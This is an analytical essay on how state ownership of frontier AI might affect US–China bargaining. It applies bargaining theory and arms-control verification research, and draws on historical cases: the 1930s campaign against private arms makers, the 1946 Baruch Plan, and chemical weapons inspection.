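# How state ownership of frontier AI changes prospects for US–China bargaining

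## State ownership and the theory of bargaining between rivals

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies build most of these systems, but governments are increasing their control over the companies. The United States and China lead the field and are nuclear-armed military rivals. If either state came to own or control its frontier AI, bargaining between them would change, but writers on the subject disagree about the direction of the change.

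Some expect state ownership to make bargaining easier, because two governments that command their own AI programmes can sign an agreement, check that the other side keeps it, hold back together or even build something jointly, without companies undercutting them. Others expect it to make bargaining harder, because a rival may see a government-run AI programme as a weapon in development and respond with preventive action, meaning force, sabotage or coercion used now to stop the other state from becoming stronger later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces this fear to the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible. But a government that believed it was possible might risk nuclear escalation to avert what it saw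 as a threat to its survival.

Both camps could be partly right, since state ownership might remove one obstacle to a deal and raise another. Political scientists have studied those obstacles for decades, mostly in disputes over armies and nuclear weapons, and much of what they found also applies to AI.

### Degrees of ownership

Full state ownership means that a government legally owns an AI developer or its systems and decides what the developer builds, what it releases and who may use its systems.

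A minority shareholding gives a government much less control than full ownership does. The government collects its share of any profit and votes its stock, and it may bargain for a board seat or a veto over a sale, but the other owners still run the business. A tenth of the shares alone does not let a government promise a foreign power that the company will stop training its next system.

A state can control an AI developer without owning shares in it. The government can direct or block what the developer does through licences, compulsory orders, secrecy rules or its influence as a customer. Weapons manufacture in the United States comes close to this. Patell and Guest point out that contractors make many US military systems, but the government decides what happens to them.

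AI can also be developed privately under ordinary law, with companies subject to the same tax, contract and safety rules as other firms. The state can still be involved as a customer. The US government has already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with military uses in mind.

In bargaining with a foreign power, a government's control of an AI developer seems to matter more than ownership, because a promise to halt development is only as credible as the government's ability to make the developer halt. Ownership still matters because it determines who pays for the programme and who profits, may determine what other secrets are kept at the same site, and affects how foreigners interpret the programme's purpose.

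### Why states fight wars that both would rather avoid

War destroys things, so two states in a dispute should both prefer some settlement to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two players who can agree on how to split $100, or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Now suppose state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and the fighting does damage worth a to A and b to B, measured as shares of whatever they dispute. Both then prefer peace as long as A's share lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever war does damage, the two sides can divide the stakes, and neither likes to gamble. An explanation of war therefore has to show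 what keeps states from settling within this range.

One of the two explanations Fearon found sound is that rivals have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They can't settle the disagreement simply by sharing what they know, because each can gain by exaggerating or hiding its strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about a largely untested army, and a convincing account of the war plan would have ruined it. The owner of an unreleased AI system is in a similar position. Claims about the system's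 power prove little, and a demonstration good enough to convince a rival may help the rival copy or counter it.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it. A deal can fail this way even when neither side has secrets or misjudges the situation.

Two states divide a prize worth 100 in each of four periods, 400 in all. Either can go to war. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 0.1 chance in every later period.

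If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190, and so can its rival. Peace would leave them 400 to share, so an even split would give each 200 and make both better off. But by period two, the declining state could get only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 by fighting, and its rival would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the rival hands over the entire prize in the first period, peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to the declining state. That is less than the 190 it can expect from fighting now, so it fights.

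To secure peace, the rising state would have to give up the whole first prize and another 90 over the remaining three periods. It would gladly promise this, since it would end up with 210 instead of 190. But when period two arrives, it can give up only 20, and nobody can make it give up the other 70.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, allows the rising state a somewhat larger promise. In his version it can credibly offer everything except what it could take by force. From period two it could take 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 of the remaining 300, which leaves 40 for the other side and brings the value of peace to 140. That still falls short of 190. The picture changes if the declining state's chance falls only to 0.4:

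| Declining state's chance of winning from period two | Value of war now | Value of peace if the rival concedes only what it must | Value of peace on Powell's more generous limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 120 | 140 | War |
| 0.4 | 190 | 210 | 230 | A deal exists |

Under the stricter calculation, the break-even point is a one-in-three chance. Decline alone therefore does not cause the war. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount a rising state can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In the first row, that amount rises by 70, from 190 to 260, while the surplus is 20.

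Powell finds the same mechanism where states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass. Computer chips plausibly belong in this class, since conceding them now gives the rival more bargaining power later. He builds on Fearon's earlier result that the weakening state keeps conceding, and nobody fights, as long as each small concession shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly. A sudden jump in those odds can end the concessions and lead to war, though if war destroys a tenth of the prize, the jump must be at least about 11 percentage points to make fighting certain. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI progress shifts the balance of power gradually or across a threshold, which nobody yet knows.

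The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI. It concludes that they, and commitment problems especially, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. As the worked example shows, this conclusion holds only if the shift in power is large and fast, the declining state sees it coming, and a war settles the matter for good. The example simply assumes the last condition by giving the winner everything from then on. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account never specifies how fighting resolves the commitment problem. This objection has some force for AI, because an attack might destroy a rival's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) but leave its researchers and their methods intact,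 so the same race resumes a few years later.

Fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders in 1914 readier to risk a general war, but Fearon did not think this preventive motive caused the war by itself. He also noted that a rising state can remove the reason to attack it by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals take compensating gains.

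### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

During the Cold War, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based the idea of arms control on "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" (*Strategy and Arms Control*, 1961, quoted in Jervis, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), called their definition the most widely used. It rests on interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

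The idea seemed odd at the time. Jervis explains that even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin found the common interest in military policy itself, where people had assumed the conflict was sharpest. Their main reason was the danger of surprise attack. If striking first brings a great advantage, a peaceful state may attack only because it expects the other to. Both are therefore safer when neither can gain by going first.

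Maurer (2018) writes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states have also used arms control to disarm and to gain an advantage over the other side, and that the successful agreements served several of these purposes at once. A government that opens talks on AI may want stability, or it may hope to freeze the competition at a moment that suits it.

Jervis also notes that this whole tradition treats states as the main actors. Private development of frontier AI fits that assumption badly. State ownership would make the assumption more accurate, but that would not by itself make the world safer.

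### The transparency–security trade-off

Any agreement to limit AI would need verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its word. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the risk of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control fails, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can admit inspectors. The paper examines why states so often refuse to do so.

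In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may answer with sanctions, strikes, an invasion or an arms build-up of its own. A deal requires the first state to be open enough that cheating would probably be detected in time, but not so open that the other side learns how to attack or outdo it, because the other side might then prefer to exploit that knowledge and drop the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival will trust an agreement only if monitoring has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and that the inspected state is safe only if that chance is no higher than 40 per cent. Then no level of openness works. If the safe limit were 75 per cent, any chance between 60 and 75 per cent would work.

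More inspection is needed when a state can cheat quickly, when cheating would bring it a large advantage, or when the banned item resembles a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. A state can safely allow less inspection when it keeps other secrets near the item being inspected.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal always exists if there is no trade-off, however strong the temptation to cheat, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive capability. Perfect monitoring would expose the cheating at once, leaving the other side no worse off than if it had never signed. A large shift in power meant war in the worked example because the decline there happens whatever anybody does, whereas in this model a state chooses whether to arm. AI progress is at least partly a choice of that kind. If each side could see that the other had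 stopped, neither would need to trust promises about how a stronger rival will behave later.

The historical record supports the theory fairly well, though the cases are few and Coe and Vaynman chose them. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could observe the construction. Talks on aircraft and armies failed. Civilian factories could switch to military production, so limits would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were.

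After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It obstructed them most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic enemies, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

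Better-designed inspections can sometimes reduce the problem. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a treaty in 1987, after American negotiators had narrowed the demand to close inspection of a single production facility. A sensor there could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

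Coe and Vaynman also address ownership directly by comparing two imaginary states. In one, civilian firms with no role in security own and run the sites that inspectors need to visit, and a free press already reports much of what there is to know. In the other, the military owns the sites and the government hides a great deal. Inspection is far more dangerous for the second state. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows a similar pattern. It provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

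This counts against the hope that state ownership makes agreements easier to verify. A government that moves frontier AI onto a military site may gain the power to promise a halt but no longer be able to prove that it has halted. Private development has less of an advantage here than it seems, however, because a company with defence contracts also has a role in security, as well as commercial secrets of its own. AI also has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates, in which states may want to curb a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

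A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it. That would be hard, because US intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy in the 1990s.

### Five questions for every case

The theory suggests where to look for an effect of ownership. Each of the following can have a different answer in the same case.

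1. Does state ownership change the number of parties? Cooperation between rivals is easier when the players are few and the shared stake is large, as Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes before modelling a pause in AI development. What counts is how many actors could wreck a deal, and a ministry or an army can do that as well as a company can.

2. Does it change the power to commit? Ownership lets a government give orders to its developer. It does nothing to bind the government's own future conduct. The rising state in the worked example had complete command of its resources and still could not make a believable promise. Private owners with rights they can defend in court might even make a sudden reversal harder, although that depends on the courts.

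3. Does it change what inspectors can see? Here the location of secrets matters more than the name on the deed. A state-owned laboratory that does only civilian research could be easier to open than a private one with a weapons contract.

4. Does it change the motive to race? Public ownership could take away the pressure to earn profits and leave the fear of falling behind, or sharpen it. It also moves the bill to the treasury, and the cost of an endless competition can itself become a reason to fight. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. He quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the expense of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

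5. Does it change how threatening the programme looks? Perhaps less than one would think. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind. Those writers treated a private firm's capability as an extension of American state power. If Beijing already sees American companies that way, formal nationalisation would tell it little that it did not believe before. It might still read the timing as a sign that Washington was preparing for something.

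### The argument that two parties bargain more easily than many

An early case for government development, made in an online forum, was roughly that unregulated private developers face a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would gain if everybody slowed down. The argument continued that an arms race between the United States and China has only two players, so they have a chance of making treaties. Their dilemma is also repeated, so each side can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Another participant replied that governments have frightening ultimate goals, and a third asked how anyone could know what those goals were.

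The argument has merit. Two governments can negotiate in a way that many competing firms cannot, and the Cold War superpowers signed agreements despite their bitter hostility. But it makes several assumptions, the first of which is that nationalisation would reduce the number of parties to two. Nationalisation in two countries would leave developers elsewhere untouched. A government also does not need to own its companies to negotiate on their behalf. If both governments can make their companies obey a treaty, the negotiation already has only two parties.

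Bargaining theory also assumes that each government acts as one player. Powell shows why this matters with a model in which rival factions compete for power inside a state. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If both states were unified, each would expect 45 from fighting, so both would accept any split that gave each side between 45 and 55. Now suppose the faction in office in one state has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, and would get nothing out of office. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 90 = 40.5 to that faction. A peaceful settlement would have to give the state 81 to match this, because the faction has only a half chance of still being in office to benefit. The other side will concede at most 55, so no settlement is acceptable to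 both. State ownership of frontier AI could make this worse if holding office came to mean controlling the AI as well.

The weakest part of the forum argument is its appeal to repeated play. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot sustain cooperation between them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. The forum argument works for frontier AI if a government that falls behind can recover and respond to a betrayal in the next round, but it fails if a single breakout, a secret or sudden advance that breaks an agreement, could be decisive.

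Even in the gentler case, a government has to detect a betrayal before it can punish it. Two players who cannot see each other's moves may cooperate no better than twenty would, and a state-owned programme on a secured military site is harder to monitor than most.

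## Ownership as a remedy for arms races: arms factories in the 1930s and atomic energy in 1946

In the 1930s, peace campaigners in Europe and the United States wanted governments to take over the private companies that made weapons. In 1946, a group of American advisers wanted an international body to take the dangerous parts of atomic energy away from governments. Both groups thought a change of owner could stop an arms race, but the campaigners blamed the race on private profit, while the advisers blamed it on rivalry between states.

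### The campaign against private arms makers

The members of the League of Nations agreed in Article 8 of its 1919 Covenant that private manufacture of weapons was "open to grave objections", and asked the League's Council to advise on how to prevent the harm it did. A League commission listed the main charges against arms companies in 1921, without ruling on whether they were true. The charges were that the companies spread war scares, bribed officials, planted false reports about other countries' military programmes, bought influence over newspapers, and formed international rings that played one country off against another.

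The case for public ownership followed from these charges. A company that sells weapons loses money when governments disarm, so it has a reason to lobby against disarmament. A government arsenal has no shareholders, and a treaty that cuts its orders saves the treasury money, but its workers and local politicians do want the orders to continue. A scandal seemed to prove the argument in 1929, when a lobbyist named William Shearer sued three American shipbuilders for fees he said they owed him, partly for work at the 1927 Geneva naval conference, which had ended without an agreement. The shipbuilders had paid a man who wanted the talks to fail, although historians mostly blame the failure on a dispute between Britain and the United States over cruisers.

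The idea of ending private arms manufacture was popular. More than 11 million people took part in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial British poll of 1934–35, and about nine in ten of them supported an international ban on making and selling arms for private profit.

State ownership posed a problem for countries that could not make the weapons they needed, whose situation Article 8 already required the Council to consider. Such countries bought from private firms abroad. If governments owned every arms firm, a small state could buy arms only with a foreign power's approval, which might not come in a crisis. It would then have good reason to build its own factories, so the world would end up with more of them. Opponents also pointed out that governments raced without help from private firms. The Soviet Union had no private arms makers, and in the 1930s it built the largest tank force in the world.

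A US Senate committee chaired by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, investigated the arms industry from 1934 to 1936. It documented bribes to foreign officials and large profits from the First World War, but found little evidence that arms makers had conspired to bring the United States into that war. Four of the seven members recommended that the government own enough plants to make its own warships, guns and ammunition, while the other three preferred strict regulation. Congress did not nationalise any plants, but it passed neutrality laws that stopped arms sales to countries at war, and required arms exporters to obtain licences.

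A British Royal Commission considered the same question in 1935 and 1936. Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, defended the private firms as a reserve Britain would need in a major war. The commissioners concluded that a state monopoly might work but was undesirable. They recommended limits on profits, tighter export licensing and more government control of the industry, and they put their main hope in an international agreement to limit arms.

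France went furthest toward state ownership. In August 1936 Léon Blum's left-wing Popular Front government passed a law that let it take over arms factories, and it soon held majority stakes in much of the aircraft industry. In September it adopted a 14-billion-franc rearmament programme, more than the generals had asked for. German troops had marched into the Rhineland that March, and French ministers wanted weapons regardless of who owned the factories.

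The French case counts against the theory that profit drives arms races, though it is a hard test because France would probably have rearmed in response to Germany under any system of ownership. Lobbyists like Shearer may matter more when governments feel safe and are undecided about arming. But nationalisation did not reduce the fear of falling behind, and in the 1930s that fear was enough to drive rearmament.

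### Why inspectors would not be enough

By 1946 the US government already owned the atomic bomb, which it had built through the wartime Manhattan Project with private contractors working to its orders. In August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Both programmes belonged to governments, so the race could not be blamed on private profit.

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three industrial executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the idea most people had at the time, that nations should promise not to build atomic bombs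 and admit inspectors to check. After seven weeks they unanimously rejected it because they thought inspection alone could not make national programmes safe, whether governments ran them directly or left them to private organisations under their control.

Their first reason was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps. A nation has to mine uranium, process it and run reactors whether it wants atomic power or bombs. An inspector who finds a working plant therefore can't tell how its owner means to use the product. Everyone would be relying on the good faith of a government that might be preparing a surprise attack.

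Inspectors would also have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the type of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would check workers as well as instruments and accounts, and would have to track where scientists, and probably students, were employed. Each visit would call the inspected country's good faith into question. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

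Inspectors also could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. They would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, in a field that was changing quickly, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers auditing other people's work.

But they thought the main difficulty was rivalry. If every nation ran its own programme, each would suspect the others of cheating, even with more inspectors, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

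This conclusion was probably too strong as a general rule. Since the 1970s, international inspectors have monitored national nuclear programmes in dozens of countries, with a good deal of success and some serious failures. But most of those countries had already decided that they did not need the bomb, while the consultants were thinking about great powers that might want it badly.

### An international owner

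The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and do all the mining. It would also own the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made bomb material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still do most other research and run safer kinds of reactor under licence.

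Putting these activities under one owner would make verification much simpler. Barnard and colleagues observed that it is far easier to detect a prohibited operation than to find out whether a lawful one is being misused. Under a treaty that just banned bombs, an inspector at a uranium mine would have to find out where the ore was going. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, and other countries could treat it as a warning.

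The Authority could also choose mines and plant designs that were easy to audit. Its engineers would see what was happening at licensed reactors when they visited to give technical advice. The consultants hoped the job would attract better people because it would involve building as well as policing.

A government could still send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants expected any UN guard to be little more than a token, so they wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one nation seized those within its borders, its rivals would have similar ones within theirs and need not be at a disadvantage. A country could still break the agreement this way, but others would see it and could do the same. The drawback was that several countries with no atomic plants in 1946 would get them, and all of these plants could be used to make bombs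 if the agreement collapsed.

Nobody could make an atomic bomb without uranium, and rich deposits of it lie in relatively few places. The scheme relied on this and on "denaturing", adding another form of the same element to reactor fuel so that the fuel would still produce power but not readily explode. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these negotiations written with AI in mind, explains that denaturing does not work. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, criticised the idea soon after the plan became public.

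Zaidi and Dafoe warn against comparing nuclear technology too closely with AI. They think nuclear supply chains are easier to control without disrupting other industries, and they note that private companies do most AI development, whereas states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. The second difference makes the 1946 case more useful for studying state ownership, because each government already controlled its own programme when the two rivals bargained.

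### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the idea of an international authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such punishment, so Baruch wanted to suspend the veto in atomic matters.

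Baruch had a practical reason for this. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought that left too little time for a long debate in the Security Council.

Critics at the time replied that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could respond as they liked, and the final sanction would be war whatever the Council's rules allowed. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto probably had no strategic value. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

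Baruch also loosened the plan's ownership provisions. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all the mining and refining. Baruch left more of this to private industry and limited the Authority's ownership or management to activities that might threaten world security. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he may have wanted to protect American companies, reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed, or avoid looking like a messenger for somebody else's proposal.

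Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a much simpler treaty. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would operate under the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

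The Soviet position on enforcement was a little less weak than this sounds. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported that Gromyko complained people had misread it, since the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He added that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace. Moscow moved further toward accepting inspection that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, says one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Foreign Minister Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

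The two sides remained far apart on ownership. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko objected to an authority with the right to possess and manage atomic plants. He argued that the American proposals aimed to secure one country's monopoly and that abolishing the veto treated the great powers as likely criminals. Soviet officials had reason to worry about who would run the new body, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. The same adviser who had asked for a better policy on inspection predicted that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. International ownership can therefore solve the problem of rivalry only if each rival believes that no single country controls the owner.

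On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had effectively failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### The dispute over who went first

The hardest disagreement was about what should come first. Baruch proposed that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the world had agreed on a system of control with penalties and put it into operation. Gromyko wanted the ban first. He told the UN Security Council that a full system of controls would take a long time to work out, and that meanwhile the United States was still making bombs and using them to apply political pressure.

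Each side asked the other to give up its protection first. If the United States destroyed its bombs, nothing would then force the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, and Soviet scientists could keep working on their own bomb. American troops were leaving Europe quickly while a large Soviet army stayed, so Washington saw the bomb as its main deterrent. If the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories first, the United States could collect information about them and then refuse to give up its bombs, or use the information to plan an attack.

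This is also a commitment problem, but it comes from the order of moves rather than a shift in power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side and an arms race 0, but whichever side moves second can take the other's concession, give nothing in return and gain 15. Neither side will then move first.

Dividing the deal into small stages can help deter cheating. If there are ten stages, each worth 1 to each side, a state that cheats at the first gains perhaps 1.5 but loses the 10 it would have gained by completing them all. Cheating is most tempting at the last stage, where it yields 1.5 instead of 1 and there are no later benefits to lose. If both sides expect cheating there, cooperation can break down at earlier stages too. A well-designed plan would therefore keep the last stage small or ensure that the benefits of cooperation continue after it.

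The stages of the American plan were badly unequal. One of the first was a survey of uranium and thorium, which would have revealed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States would have surrendered its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because Washington could have withdrawn halfway through with little loss.

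The United States would have taken some risk too. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The consultants' report, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, conceded that any plan of international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, but it expected the monopoly to end anyway. The committee also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, the point on which the Soviet Union most needed a promise.

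State ownership did not help with any of this. Truman could have ordered American bomb production to stop, and Stalin could have ordered Soviet mines opened to inspectors, but neither could prove that he would keep to the order once he had what he wanted from the other. International ownership might have solved the problem in the long run by taking legal control of the plants away from both governments. But one government would have had to start handing over its plants before the other did.

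Verification was just as difficult. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. The transparency–security trade-off was severe because inspectors could have revealed targets for an attack, and a more open country might have been harder for Stalin to rule.

Government control also affected how well the American side understood its position. Groves controlled access to atomic secrets, so he could dismiss opponents as ignorant of the facts. He usually said the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman came to expect a long American monopoly largely because of him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A government that expected its monopoly to last four years instead of 20 might have bargained harder for a deal in 1946,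 although it might also have considered war more seriously.

Having a single legal owner for atomic energy also did not give the United States a unified policy. The State Department, Congress, the armed services and Baruch's own advisers competed to control atomic diplomacy. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything so disorganised.

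### Whether either side wanted a deal

A commitment problem can explain the failure only if both sides would have preferred an agreement they could trust. Many historians doubt that they would have. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union wanted propaganda as well as information about the American programme. In their view, better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Baruch and his team thought they had already offered as much as the United States safely could, and preferred no deal to a weaker one.

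This judgement does not apply to everyone involved. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, and American policy was less settled at the start of 1946 than by the summer. The evidence about Soviet motives is also thinner. The cables Holloway examined show Stalin and Molotov paying close attention to the wording of Soviet proposals, but he cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. A reasonable alternative to Baruch's plan would have been useful to them either way, because it would help deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly.

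Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, no deal was possible, and the order of the stages mattered little. But if he wanted one because he could not believe the Americans would disarm, the commitment problem helps explain why he was unwilling to agree. Gromyko's remarks fit both readings, and the second seems to me at least as plausible.

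Several American generals favoured a preventive war while the United States still had an atomic monopoly. In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants with atomic bombs unless it accepted the Baruch Plan, which was meant to remove the danger of national ownership.

The government never issued such an ultimatum. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to a public tired of war and partly to overconfidence about the American lead. The United States also lacked the means to enforce one. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, its planners did not know where many Soviet facilities were, and they expected the Red Army to overrun much of Europe in response.

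## Inspecting chemical companies and missing a state germ-weapons programme

The American atomic plan of 1946 was based on the view that inspection alone could not make national programmes safe. Governments later relied on inspection for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit about 200 industrial sites a year, many of them owned by private companies. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. For most of that treaty's first two decades, a Soviet state agency that officially made vaccines and medicines secretly developed germ weapons.

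The two treaties cover different technologies and work in different ways. These differences may explain more than ownership does about why private companies appear easier to inspect than states.

### Declarations and routine inspections

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each government to declare the chemical weapons it owns and any others in places under its "jurisdiction or control". The same wording covers weapons factories, so a government can't avoid its duties by moving a factory into private hands. Each government must also make violations a crime for people and companies on its territory. Companies report to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the treaty. As a result, thousands of companies in the treaty's 193 member states obey it without having been parties to the negotiation.

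Inspectors can't treat every chemical plant as a possible weapons factory, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. It also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025:

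| Category | What it covers | Examples | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and ingredients with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 10 |
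| Other plants | Larger producers of unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary chemical works | 130 |

At a typical commercial plant, inspectors check the site and its records against the government's declaration. They seldom analyse samples. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions only six sampling missions for the year. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March 2026 that travel costs and security problems might keep it from completing the 2026 inspections.

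The inspectors also watched governments destroy their weapons. The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, and reports that 72,304 tonnes have been destroyed since 1997. India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC, reports that 14 countries declared 97 weapons factories, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Verification worked even though states owned these stockpiles and soldiers guarded many of them, because the governments had admitted what they owned and agreed to get rid of it.

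### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. If another government suspects a hidden programme, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in the country, whether a company or an army runs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The team can't include citizens of the accusing or accused country. The two sides may argue for days about the boundary of the site while inspectors watch the exits, but the host must let them inside within 108 hours of landing, which could be five days after the first warning.

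Inspectors may check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This matters less for chemical weapons, which armies need by the tonne, than it would for biological weapons, because one person could carry out a vial of bacteria.

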